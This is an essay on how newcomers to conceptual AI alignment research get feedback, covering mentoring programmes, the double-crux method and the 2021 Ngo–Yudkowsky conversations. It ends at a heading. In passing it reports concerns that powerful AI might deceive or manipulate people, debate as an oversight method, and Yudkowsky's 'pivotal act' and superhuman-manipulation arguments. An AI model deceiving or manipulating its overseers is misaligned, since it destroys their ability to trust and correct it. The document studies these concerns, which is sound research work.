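# Written dialogues and double-crux in mentoring conceptual AI alignment research

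## Why conceptual alignment research relies on conversation for feedback

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour rule by rule, and a trained system can act as though it pursues goals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, points out that it is hard to understand or control what such a system is "trying" to do, and that a powerful one could cause harm if it tried to manipulate and deceive people.

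Much alignment research is experimental, but conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and thought experiment, often about systems that nobody has built yet. Newcomers have few experimental results to learn from, so they learn largely by talking with more experienced researchers in long meetings, comments on drafts, internet forums and written dialogues. Some use a procedure called double-crux, in which two people look for the belief their disagreement depends on.

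### What makes the work conceptual

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work can be checked with a number, such as whether a language model predicts text better than its predecessor. In ordinary science the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was good or what its result means, but further experiments and formal proofs keep correcting the answers, and experts tend to converge. Conceptual researchers have neither experiments nor proofs to correct them. They think, argue and reach a view, but don't later learn whether they were right. Carlsmith's clearest cases are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he considers the human record of judging such work "pretty weak", though better than nothing.

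One of his examples from alignment is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Debate is meant for cases where an AI system knows so much more than its human supervisor that the supervisor cannot check its answers directly. Two copies of the system argue for opposite answers, each attacking the other's case, and the supervisor picks a winner. Developers train the system to win these debates, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy because it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

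Researchers can stage such debates with today's models, on questions with known answers, and count how often the judge gets it right. But the method is meant for cases where no human knows the answer and the debaters may be far better at persuading than the judge is at spotting bad arguments. In Carlsmith's thought experiment about such cases, untrained online workers listen to AI systems debate a new piece of string theory. The workers seem badly placed to say whether the physics is right, and human physicists might be no better placed to judge superhuman physics. For now, researchers have to judge by argument whether the analogy holds.

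The boundary between conceptual and testable work moves. Some ideas about deceptive systems were purely theoretical until improved models made them testable. Carlsmith therefore reserves the word "conceptual" for work that nobody can test before it has to be judged.

Mathematics does not remove the difficulty, although much of this work aims at theorems. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from some definitions, but not that the definition of "agent" or "trust" captures what people were worried about. At MATS, a ten-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, Abram Demski mentors a stream on when one reasoning process should come to trust another. He warns that an applicant with excellent mathematics and no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. According to MATS's page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, ARC wants fellows who can do productive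 research without a formal problem statement, because its researchers spend much of their time looking for the right formalisation.

### What a beginner needs to find out

A careful friend can often help a newcomer check whether the argument for a proposal like debate is valid. It is harder to find out whether the problem the proposal addresses is worth working on, and when to give up on it.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) illustrates what can happen when those answers are slow to come. Thomas Kwa spent a year, from September 2022, with a team of junior researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team would take up a problem, discover after some days or months that it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and drop it. Kwa felt they learned very little from this. Unlike a failed experiment, an abandoned line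 of thought may leave no result, only the impression that it was going nowhere. The team later spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher from outside the project, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. This is one participant's account of a project he found frustrating, but it shows that an experienced outsider could provide information in a conversation that the team had not found in months of work.

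Neel Nanda, in *My Research Process* (2025), argues that researchers acquire this judgment slowly because feedback on it arrives slowly, especially for large decisions such as choosing a project. A mentor can give feedback sooner, and Nanda treats the mentor's answers as "supervised data", the machine-learning term for examples labelled with the right answer. He advises learners to predict each answer before they hear it. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* opens with a similar drill, in which the learner lists research ideas and has a mentor they respect rate each one. Olah concedes that a rating is usually worse evidence than carrying out the idea, but a learner can collect vastly more ratings than finished projects.

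Both are known for their work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where experiments are plentiful. A mentor's rating there is a quick forecast of a result that will probably arrive, so it eventually becomes clear which mentors forecast badly. In conceptual work, the result may never arrive. A student who learns to predict a mentor's ratings perfectly may have learned what is true or only what this mentor likes, and can't tell which from the ratings alone. A second opinion is of limited help because experts agree only partly about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant.

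### Judgment, cruxes and deference

Research judgment, which Nanda and Olah call taste, is the ability to tell which problems, arguments and approaches are promising before results are in. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words. A senior researcher may feel within a minute that a proposal will fail but need an hour to work out why. This is one reason to talk to senior researchers as well as read their papers. A paper contains the reasons its author managed to state, while in conversation a learner can present one case after another and see how the researcher reacts.

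A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change the holder's mind about the claim in dispute. For example, a student might find debate promising because she thinks lies are harder to defend than to expose. That belief is her crux if she would give up on debate after learning it was false. If her mentor rejects debate because he believes the opposite, and would change his mind if he turned out to be wrong, they have a double-crux and know what to discuss next.

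Suppose instead that the mentor frowns and says debate will not work, and the student drops it. This is deference, which means adopting another person's conclusion because of who holds it, without seeing why it is true. Deferring is often sensible, since the mentor is more likely to be right, but it doesn't develop the student's own judgment. She may also lose track of her independent impression, meaning what she would believe from her own evidence before adjusting for what others think.

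The temptation to defer presumably grows with the status gap, meaning the difference in reputation, seniority or power over careers between people in a conversation. A wide gap also encourages self-censorship, in which someone withholds a doubt, question or disagreement for fear of the reaction. So the person best placed to correct a beginner may be the least likely to hear what the beginner really thinks.

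### A small and connected field

A few institutions recur in the history of these conversations, and they overlap a good deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest, MIRI, in 2000, and it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022. It has since turned to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025), so its mentoring of theorists is mostly in the past.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops of four and a half days, and it spread double-crux, a technique for working through disagreements, among people who work on AI safety. CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025. It also recruited for MIRI, and many of its donors gave for that reason. Anna Salamon, who was often in charge during the active years, writes in CFAR's *What's going on at CFAR?* that the staff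 presented themselves as having more epistemic authority than Salamon now thinks was warranted.

LessWrong is a public forum about human reasoning that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings and hosts much discussion of AI. In 2018, its team launched the AI Alignment Forum as a more selective venue for researchers. The new forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* put the number of people who could post there without review at 50 to 100 and directed newcomers to LessWrong for feedback. As a rule of thumb, anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop belongs on the Alignment Forum.

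In most sciences, journals and conferences help judge research. Alignment researchers often bypass them, partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) that the wait at even the fastest conferences is about three months. Transformer, whose own main funder also pays for much of the field, warns that people who work, live and socialise in the same few neighbourhoods can mistake groupthink for truth. A beginner's mentor, forum commenter and grant-maker may all be friends, so if all three agree, their opinions may be worth little more than one.

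### Live or delayed, private or public, equal or unequal

The forms of conversation differ in how fast the reply comes, who else can read it, and how the speakers stand to one another.

| Form | Timing | Audience | Standing of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-crux | Live | Usually private | Works best between near-equals |
| Published dialogue or transcript | Live, or spread over days | Public | Varies |
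| Mentoring meeting | Live | Private | Unequal |
| Inline comments (remarks attached to passages of a shared draft) | Hours or days later | A few invited readers | Often unequal |
| Forum thread | Hours to years later | Public | Mixed, with reputation scores on display |
| Dialogue with an imagined critic, whose objections the author writes and then tries to answer | No second speaker | Private until the author publishes | The author plays both parts |

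A written dialogue can start slowly and resume after a long break. In the dialogue about MIRI, nine days passed between Bird Concept's opening question and Kwa's first answer. After that, the replies came minutes apart. Eleven days later, Kwa added that he still stood by what he had written about his feelings towards the project.

Fast feedback matters when terms are unsettled, because a live partner can interrupt a misunderstanding, while an author who waits a week for comments may write ten more pages based on it. But slower exchanges give both people time to think. Publishing an exchange lets strangers learn from it and correct it, but also gives each speaker a reputation to protect. A mentor's greater experience makes their reaction valuable, but it also makes the student reluctant to argue with it.

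Evidence about which forms of conversation work is limited. Most of it is either first-person testimony from people who chose to take part and chose what to report, or experiments in other settings with people who were not alignment researchers. Testimony can show that something happens, but it is much worse at showing how often it happens or whether another format would have worked better.

### Theory mentoring in 2025 and 2026

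Good mentors are scarce. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years by late 2025. The MATS theory track for autumn 2026 was based on the premise that experiments alone may not solve the hardest safety problems. One of its streams works on tasks described as "conceptual", meaning that they are hard to verify and lack clear ground truth, but argument still seems to make progress on them.

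Contact time varied by mentor. Demski's default was a weekly hour alone with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting. Fellows at ARC met their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours was not uncommon. Another mentor planned to be there in person about two days a week and generally available for discussion, while the mentor for a stream on AI welfare offered an hour online and answers by email or Slack. At the low end, a fellow got about ten hours of one-on-one time with a mentor over the programme.

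Other programmes mix teaching and mentoring differently. Iliad split an earlier residency into a month of taught coursework and three months of mentored research, both in London (*Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, 2026). It then added three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because it believed little time remains before very powerful AI (Iliad, 2026). PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology with AI safety mentors for three months.

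The AFFINE seminar, held for thirty participants at a chateau near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, was the sharpest departure. It told applicants that they would spend the month learning, teaching one another and practising debate, and would not attempt novel research. Its organisers write in *AFFINE: a retrospective* that mentoring one by one "doesn't scale well", because there are too few good mentors. They still brought mentors in, but also built an app on which participants could offer to explain a topic, and they report that most learning came from peers. They think this matters more as AI improves, because models are getting very good at well-specified problems whose answers can be clearly checked, which leaves people to find the right question.

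A month after the seminar, participants rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10, though these are self-reports with no comparison group. Peer teaching narrows the status gap, and explaining an idea is a fair test of whether one understands it. Peer teaching seems less suited to telling a beginner that a problem is hopeless, because a fellow beginner has not watched many attempts fail.

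The organisers of AFFINE also failed to stop participants worrying about status. They argue that the field gives funding and prestige to work that is easy to show, and that programmes lasting a few months push newcomers towards such work. MATS, for example, expects a paper, report or similar product by the end, though it also expects many theory fellows to go on refining their results. The organisers told AFFINE participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through the month, the organisers called a mandatory session to tell everyone to stop trying to guess.

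## Double-crux: finding the belief a disagreement turns on

A mentor and a student can argue for an hour about whether a project is worth continuing without identifying the reason they disagree. Double-crux is a procedure for finding that reason. It came out of CFAR, and Duncan Sabien, an instructor there, published a long explanation of it in 2016. He considered the core idea fairly settled but the execution still "in flux", and at least six people, including Anna Salamon and Eli Tyre, were trying variations.

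Double-crux began from a complaint about how people normally argue. Someone who wants to win has a reason to hide which of their beliefs matter most, because an opponent would attack those. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, describes a debater who buries the real reason in a list of eleven supporting points and hopes the other side will waste time on the rest. The opponent has to guess which point matters. But people know the structure of their own beliefs far better than anyone else does, so two people who both want the truth can save a lot of effort by telling each other which beliefs matter most.

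*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observed that double-crux had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth, perhaps because it is hard to teach without many examples. Tyre later taught it more than anyone else at CFAR and no longer endorses Sabien's original five steps as the best way to run a conversation, though Tyre's version shares most of its moves with Sabien's.

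### How the procedure works

Suppose a student has spent two months on a definition of honesty for AI systems. The definition wrongly counts a system as honest if it misleads people using only true statements. The student wants to carry on, but the mentor thinks it is time to stop.

They begin by stating the claim they disagree about, specifically enough to act on. "This is promising" is a poor start, because they may mean different things by "promising". "The proposal deserves three more months of the student's time" is better. CFAR advises people to argue about actions and particular cases where they can, and to use numbers instead of vague words. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that they meant anything from 20% to 80%. Tyre, in *Some things I think about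 Double Crux and related topics*, estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people get specific, and that being specific accounts for about 60% of the technique's power.

Next, the student and mentor each write down their own cruxes, alone, by asking what would change their mind. If asking "why do I believe this?" produces nothing, CFAR suggests describing the future one expects and noticing which parts of the story matter. When they imagine the next three months, the student sees everything good happening after the hole in the definition is closed, while the mentor sees the student patching one hole and opening another.

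Then they compare lists, looking for a belief they disagree about that would lead either of them to change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. They are lucky here, since both lists contain some version of "the hole is fixable".

Lists don't usually line up this neatly. In Tyre's experience, shared cruxes mostly turn up when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it is a crux for them too. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* breaks this into four moves, which a third person can guide as facilitator, and illustrates them with a silly example about tea. Barbra thinks nobody should drink it. The facilitator asks why, and Barbra confirms that the reason is that tea causes cancer. The facilitator then asks whether Barbra would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer. Barbra says yes, so this is a crux for Barbra. Alex, who loves tea, doesn't think it causes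 cancer but would turn against it on finding out that it did, so they have a double-crux. Real conversations seldom go this smoothly. Each move can take fifteen minutes, partly because people tend to make their point over many paragraphs and someone has to condense it into a sentence they will accept.

Once the student and mentor have a shared crux, they make it concrete enough to test. For example, they might replace "the hole is fixable", which they could argue about indefinitely, with "within two weeks, the student can write a version that handles misleading truths and survives an hour of counterexamples from a colleague". Before relying on the new crux, each of them imagines hearing that the fix worked, then that it failed, and watches for any hesitation. If the mentor imagines a successful fix and still doesn't want to give the project three more months, the mentor has another reason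 that nobody has mentioned yet.

They can then run the test or look for the belief underneath the crux. Perhaps the student expects a fix because a similar hole in an earlier definition was easy to close, while the mentor thinks the two holes are only superficially alike. They can repeat the procedure on this new disagreement. Tyre recommends writing down the whole chain where both people can see it.

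Sabien counts the conversation as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. In a simple example from LessWrong's *Double Crux*, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because only one of them thinks it contains crocodiles. Both accept that crocodiles would make it unsafe, so they can stop arguing about swimming and look for crocodiles. Cruxes in conceptual research are rarely so easy to check. A chain of them may well end in a judgment that nobody knows how to test, but identifying that judgment is still useful.

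### The same idea in probabilities

CFAR's basic definition of a crux is all-or-nothing, since giving the belief up either changes your mind or doesn't. But CFAR also wanted people to use the technique when one of them is 60% sure of something and the other 90%, and for that it helps to write the definition in credences. Call the claim A and the candidate crux B. A person's credence in A is then

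P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B)

B is a crux to the extent that P(A if B) and P(A if not B) are far apart. It is a double-crux if they are far apart for both people, in the same direction, and the two people also disagree about B itself. Some made-up numbers for the honesty project:

| | Student | Mentor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the fix will work (the crux) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
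| Credence that the proposal deserves three months, if the fix works | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| The same, if the fix fails | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The same, overall | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The student's 0.69 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, and the mentor's 0.17 is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, so they start 0.52 apart. If they learned that the fix works, the student would go up to 0.9 and the mentor to 0.8. If they learned that it fails, they would drop to 0.2 and 0.1. Either way they would end up 0.10 apart, so about four-fifths of their disagreement is about whether the fix works. The rest may come from the mentor's lower opinion of research on definitions in general.

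Suppose they argue instead about whether today's language models have goals. The student's credence is 0.8 and the mentor's is 0.2, the same gap as on the fix. But the answer hardly matters to the project. The student would put the claim at 0.70 if models have goals and 0.65 if they don't, and the mentor would put it at 0.21 and 0.16. Settling the question would only shrink the gap on the claim from 0.52 to 0.49. The argument could easily take up the whole meeting, though, because the question is interesting and they really do disagree about it.

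A belief can also be a crux for only one person. Say the mentor has several other objections, and would put the claim at 0.26 if the fix worked and 0.16 if it failed. That still gives 0.17 overall. If the fix fails, they nearly agree, with the student at 0.20 and the mentor at 0.16. But if it works, the student rises to 0.9 and the mentor only to 0.26, so they are further apart than when they started.

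Forecasting researchers use similar arithmetic. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, scores questions about AI by how much the answers would change a forecast. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* raises the difficulty that two people may not divide the problem up in the same terms. The mentor may never have thought about the project in terms of this particular hole, and if so, they made up the 0.8 and 0.1 when asked.

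### Aumann's theorem, and why conclusions are not enough

If the student and the mentor are both reasonable, they could skip double-crux, tell each other their overall estimates and adjust until they agree. As background to the method, Sabien cites a theorem that might seem to support doing this.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must have the same credence in a claim, and so cannot "agree to disagree", if three conditions hold. They must have the same prior, meaning the same credences before either receives any private evidence. They must revise those credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. And their current credences must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

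The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between the student and the mentor. These can be sorted into groups by what the student might have privately observed. The student's credence must be 0.69 in every group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is 0.69, so the average over all the situations is also 0.69. If the same situations are sorted by what the mentor might have observed, the same reasoning gives an average of 0.17. But both numbers are the average probability of the same claim over the same situations with the same prior, so they should be equal. At least one of the conditions must have failed.

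These assumptions nearly always fail in real disagreements. A senior researcher and a beginner have different priors because their experience differs, and neither calculates precisely. Sabien says that the ideas behind double-crux are well understood but limited in scope, and that CFAR's extension of them to all kinds of disagreement is informal and hasn't been formally studied.

Even where the theorem applies, two people can agree without having shared what they know. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Whatever they see, each has a credence of 0.5 that the coins match, and both know this, so they agree. They could exchange credences repeatedly and learn nothing, but if each said "heads" or "tails", they would know whether the coins match.

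A mentor's 0.17 is a similar sort of announcement. A student who defers to it and moves from 0.69 to 0.17 still doesn't know that the mentor's doubts are about the hole in the definition. And if the student worked out half of a fix last week, the mentor won't hear about it, because the student has already given in.

### Beliefs that rest on many reasons

The best-known critique, Gregory Lewis's *Contra double crux* (2017), argues that thoughtful people rarely have a crux on difficult subjects. They weigh many considerations, and losing any one of them would shift their credence only a little. Two people whose views both depend on the same single belief must be rarer still.

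One of Lewis's examples was whether MIRI did good research, a question he had a bet about with Carl Shulman, another researcher. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but he saw no reason why Shulman should do so if Shulman lost, since Shulman could still think well of MIRI on other grounds.

Tyre has often heard this objection and reports finding double-cruxes even where people expected none. If a view rested on fifty independent considerations, Tyre argues, it would be a strange coincidence for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. More likely, some underlying belief makes Alice and Bob read all the evidence differently, and that "generating belief" is the crux. In a reply to Lewis, Tyre compared this to having many good reasons to think that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second squared, and then learning that one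 is on the Moon. The textbooks and school experiments were sound, but they no longer bear on the question.

This is a good argument that large disagreements have a common cause. It is less convincing as an argument that the cause will be a belief anyone can state and test. A mentor may distrust a whole family of proposals after watching similar ones fail for twenty years, and that distrust may come from something closer to a habit of attention than a proposition. Tyre thinks people can nearly always put such intuitions into words. But people can also manufacture a crux by bundling their reasons together, which, as a reader of Sabien's chapter pointed out, is only slightly better than naming the original claim. Something like this happened in one of Tyre's practice sessions, where two people disagreed about whether advertising was bad on balance. Their double-crux was how bad the bad parts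 of advertising were, which met the definition but did little to bridge the disagreement.

The value of the technique should depend heavily on how often real double-cruxes exist. Sabien told Lewis in 2017 that finding them in only 10% to 25% of disagreements would be a reason to lean towards dropping it. In a later discussion under the handbook chapter, a sceptical reader reasoned that if a belief has a single crux about a third of the time, both people will have one in roughly a tenth of disagreements, and their cruxes will match in perhaps 5% of disagreements. The person answering from CFAR's experience agreed that 5% sounded about right, and added that CFAR had come to teach "the spirit of double crux" more than the literal technique. Tyre, however, calls double-cruxes common, though Tyre and the commenters may be counting different things.

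On the strict definition, Lewis seems to have been right. The probabilistic version is easier to defend because it only requires a belief that accounts for more of the disagreement than the alternatives do, not one that settles it entirely.

Lewis would reply that good philosophers already do that and nobody needs a new word for it. In the discussions Lewis admired, people offer the considerations that weigh most with them and rank these by how likely their credences are to shift and by how much. They discuss the first until that stops being useful, then move on to the next. They don't need to find a shared belief, and they stop when reading something would help more. By contrast, a reader of Sabien's chapter had watched people who knew no medicine search their own beliefs for a crux about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when they needed a textbook.

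Sabien thought this method overlapped with double-crux by about 85%, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. They disagreed mainly about what makes disagreements productive. According to Lewis, people who are already curious, honest and willing to change their minds will disagree well by almost any method, and double-crux is wrongly given the credit. Sabien answered that telling people to have these virtues doesn't produce them, but having people look for cruxes somehow does. In an informal trial at one workshop, the half that learned double-crux did better than the half that heard a talk on good discussion. But nobody had told the second half to make their disagreements concrete, which may explain the whole difference.

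### Cruxes that are not the real reason

People can also be sincerely mistaken about what their crux is. Lewis proposed a test. If you would certainly reject a claim on learning that its crux was false, you can't be more confident of the claim than of the crux. Someone might be 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad and name as their crux that it would cause a recession, but be only 60% sure of the recession. Since they say they would drop their objection if there were no recession, they can be at most 60% sure that the rise would be bad. Lewis offered five-to-one odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would fail this test. The student with the honesty project narrowly passes, with 0.7 for the crux and 0.69 for the claim.

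A reader of Tyre's four-move guide noted that a mistaken crux may be a consequence of someone's view rather than a cause of it. The student may believe the hole is fixable because the approach seems elegant. If the fix fails, the approach will seem just as elegant, and the student will probably look for another fix. Sabien allows for this and treats it as a discovery that the person had other, unstated reasons.

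Incentives make double-crux even harder. Tyre thinks they strongly shape what people believe, and is therefore less optimistic about such techniques. A student whose next grant depends on the project has a motive to think a flaw in it is small, while a mentor who has publicly dismissed the approach has a motive to think the flaw is large. Candour is harder still in front of an audience, because a casual listener can mistake "this would change my mind" for "this is true".

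A reader of Sabien's chapter raised the most worrying case for mentoring, in which someone learns double-crux from a charismatic teacher with high status in their social circle. The belief they examine has no crux, but both want the technique to work, so together they make one up. The learner leaves impressed, and the teacher counts the session as a success. The respondent from CFAR found this plausible, but said that the estimates already allowed for it and drew on later evidence, including cases where the facts came in and someone did not change their mind. Even so, about half of the 124 workshop participants in one CFAR sample said they had found a double-crux, typically in a twenty-minute exercise. That is ten times the 5% that the respondent later accepted. Some participants no doubt used a looser definition, but some very likely said they had found one just to be obliging.

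### When one party is the mentor

CFAR lists good faith among the requirements for double-crux, along with humility, curiosity and a belief that the question has an answer. Sabien defends good faith by analogy with a bag of marbles, 70% of them black. Someone guessing the colour of each marble should say black every time, even though 30% of the guesses will be wrong. In the same way, if most people argue honestly, always assuming honesty leads to the fewest misjudgments. But making the fewest misjudgments doesn't always do the least harm. A student may lose a recommendation by wrongly assuming that a mentor welcomes disagreement, but loses only one useful conversation by wrongly assuming the opposite, so caution can be rational for the student even when most mentors are kind.

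Tyre thinks the technique can work without good faith on both sides, and even when only one person knows they are using it. CFAR is warier of one-sided use. If someone already feels under attack, they may take "let's talk about the underlying reasons for our beliefs" as a trap. If a mentor who controls a student's funding says it, the student could hear a request for information to use against them.

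The simplest protection is for each person to write down an answer before they talk. CFAR recommends this for everyone, to stop people anchoring on their partner's thoughts. One instructor who ran the exercise at effective altruism conferences found that participants who skipped this step influenced each other and had less fruitful conversations. The step is close to essential between a mentor and a student, because a student who hears 0.17 first will probably not report 0.69, and may not notice the change. The student should write down all three numbers, since the mentor's opinion can also influence what the student thinks would follow if the fix worked. The student then has a record of their independent impression, whatever they decide to do afterwards.

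Separating the numbers also lets the student defer to the mentor on one of them rather than on the whole claim. Suppose the student thinks the mentor is a better judge of whether holes like this get fixed, so adopts the mentor's 0.1 for the fix and keeps everything else. The student's credence in the claim becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which is most of the way to the mentor's 0.17. The student knows exactly which number they took on trust and can check it in two weeks.

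The mentor needs to open their own reasons to scrutiny as much as the student does. Tyre suggests that the facilitator should usually begin with whoever is making the positive claim. In mentoring that is nearly always the student, so the conversation can turn into an oral exam that tests only the student's reasons. CFAR advises people who want candour to go first, by showing how their own belief could turn out false and saying where they are unsure. A mentor who opens with "I'd change my mind if you could handle this one case" gives the student something to work on and makes it safer to disagree.

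Often the mentor won't be able to name a crux, because the judgment is tacit. Tyre's method is then to invent many examples and vary them until it becomes clear what triggers the intuition. The student could ask whether the mentor would still object if the definition covered only written answers, or only systems that cannot plan ahead, or if somebody else had already fixed the hole. A student doesn't need any status to do this, and it may be the most useful thing a beginner can take from double-crux.

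It also helps to have a third person facilitate. Tyre recommends this for practically every difficult conversation, because the people arguing have no attention left to steer it. A mentor who both argues and facilitates also ends up deciding when the student has found a "real" crux. For the test at the end, a colleague should be the one to attack the repaired definition, because the mentor has already predicted that it will fail.

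Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours to double-crux a serious disagreement, and spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and translating each person's ideas into terms the other can follow. A MATS fellow with only ten hours of a mentor's time could fit in at most two such conversations. It makes sense to save them for decisions like whether to spend another three months on a project, and otherwise to settle for asking "what would change your mind?"

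## The 2021 conversations between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a written conversation to find out why they disagreed about the difficulty of alignment. Spectators watched, and the two then published nearly every word, so outsiders could see a kind of conversation that usually happens in private. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought alignment was extremely hard. Ngo, a researcher from outside MIRI, was unsure, and thought the previous decade of AI had made the easier possibilities more likely. Yudkowsky opened by hoping they could resolve the question that day, but they typed for about eleven hours over three days and didn't resolve it.

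### The set-up

The conversations took place on Discord, a chat service, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. They began on 5 September and continued on 8 and 14 September. The plan was to talk for about 90 minutes, break for food and suggestions from spectators, and then talk for another 90. Every message is timestamped, so readers can see whether a reply came at once or after seven minutes, and that the sessions usually ended close to midnight for Ngo. Between sessions, Ngo summarised both sides in a shared document, Yudkowsky corrected the wording, and Soares added several pages of notes.

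MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, reordered some messages, and removed the names of people who didn't want to appear. Ngo and Yudkowsky knew that strangers would read the transcripts, and this affected what they said. Yudkowsky wouldn't speculate about how to build more powerful AI. Ngo avoided geopolitics partly because making claims about it in public felt more sensitive. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages, but Yudkowsky preferred not to say anything that would need cutting, because the rest of the debate would make less sense without it.

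Other researchers joined over the following months, and the series, known as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, grew to nearly 200,000 words. Paul Christiano, for example, argued with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress after Ngo asked for a response to one of Christiano's essays. The series ended with an open discussion on LessWrong in March 2022.

The transcripts are better evidence of how hard it can be to explain an intuition than of how a beginner behaves in front of someone powerful. Yudkowsky didn't supervise Ngo's work or control his funding, and Ngo disagreed with him freely. Yudkowsky had an intuition he considered vital and had failed to get across to many people. Ngo was well informed and patient, and spent much of the time asking him to explain it. If explaining was hard with Ngo, it is probably harder with a newcomer who is afraid to say "I don't follow".

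### A crux after sixteen minutes

Yudkowsky began by saying that once a few groups can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, he expected them to have between three months and two years before too many others could build it and somebody destroyed the world. To prevent this, he thought one of the first groups would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act" drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses this as an illustration, not a proposal, because it is about as powerful and as far outside normal politics as the act he actually has in mind.

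Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would need a far more trustworthy AI than other options, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Sixteen minutes into the conversation, Ngo answered that this seemed like a crux for him.

Ngo then asked what made such work so dangerous, since solving intellectual problems seemed to him quite different from trying to achieve things in the world. He could imagine AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and pursuing them over long periods. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without it also gaining the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two skills are almost the same.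 He thought alignment research and taking over the world overlapped in a similar way, though less obviously.

Ngo picked theorem-proving as a cleaner case to argue about. He thought an AI trained on mathematics might become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded that a system might plausibly prove one very hard theorem by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching hard. He thought that if aliens promised to save the world in return for that proof, building such a system would be the obvious thing to work on. But he thought that no real proof would save the world, and that alignment research wasn't much like proving theorems.

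Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first session on theorem-provers, a case where they largely agreed. Yudkowsky could accept that a theorem-prover might be safe and remain just as pessimistic, so its safety was not a double-crux. They disagreed about how much alignment research resembles theorem-proving. Ngo recognised this as they broke for lunch, and said he wanted to pursue it next.

Just before the break, Ngo had also restated Yudkowsky's view that mathematics, alignment research and taking over the world all draw on the same deep problem-solving patterns, including reasoning towards goals. In this view, AI can beat humans at some of these tasks without the patterns, but people overestimate how far that will go. Yudkowsky mainly added that he was describing what would happen first with methods like those in use then, rather than what was possible in principle.

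After the break, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarise his position in turn. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could do so "in a non-straw way". He saw a huge distance between solving alignment and printing out proofs, and couldn't give a good account of why Ngo thought they had much to do with each other. Ngo explained that he saw both as scientific problems and had started with theorems because they were the clearer case. Yudkowsky's honest answer cleared up a misunderstanding, but it also meant that he had spent an hour and a half arguing against a position he couldn't state. Asking for a paraphrase twenty minutes in would have saved them some time.

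For the rest of the day, Ngo repeatedly described ways in which AI could be capable but limited, and Yudkowsky asked what anyone could do with such an AI. One of Ngo's examples was an AI trained on experiments lasting a few days, which might lose coherence if it ran for a month, much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did in long texts. Yudkowsky remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts weren't very specific.

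Ngo did name two others in writing. AI could monitor every AGI project closely enough for the US and China to trust each other in a joint one, or it could produce evidence of danger frightening enough to make leaders restrict the technology. Yudkowsky said that monitoring at the level required was politically impossible, and that sufficiently compelling evidence amounted to superhuman manipulation, one of the worst tasks to try to make safe. Ngo didn't pursue either idea, because he thought he and Yudkowsky were better placed to discuss how minds work than how governments work. That was a reasonable choice, but it left Yudkowsky's strongest question unanswered.

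### What Yudkowsky meant by "consequentialism"

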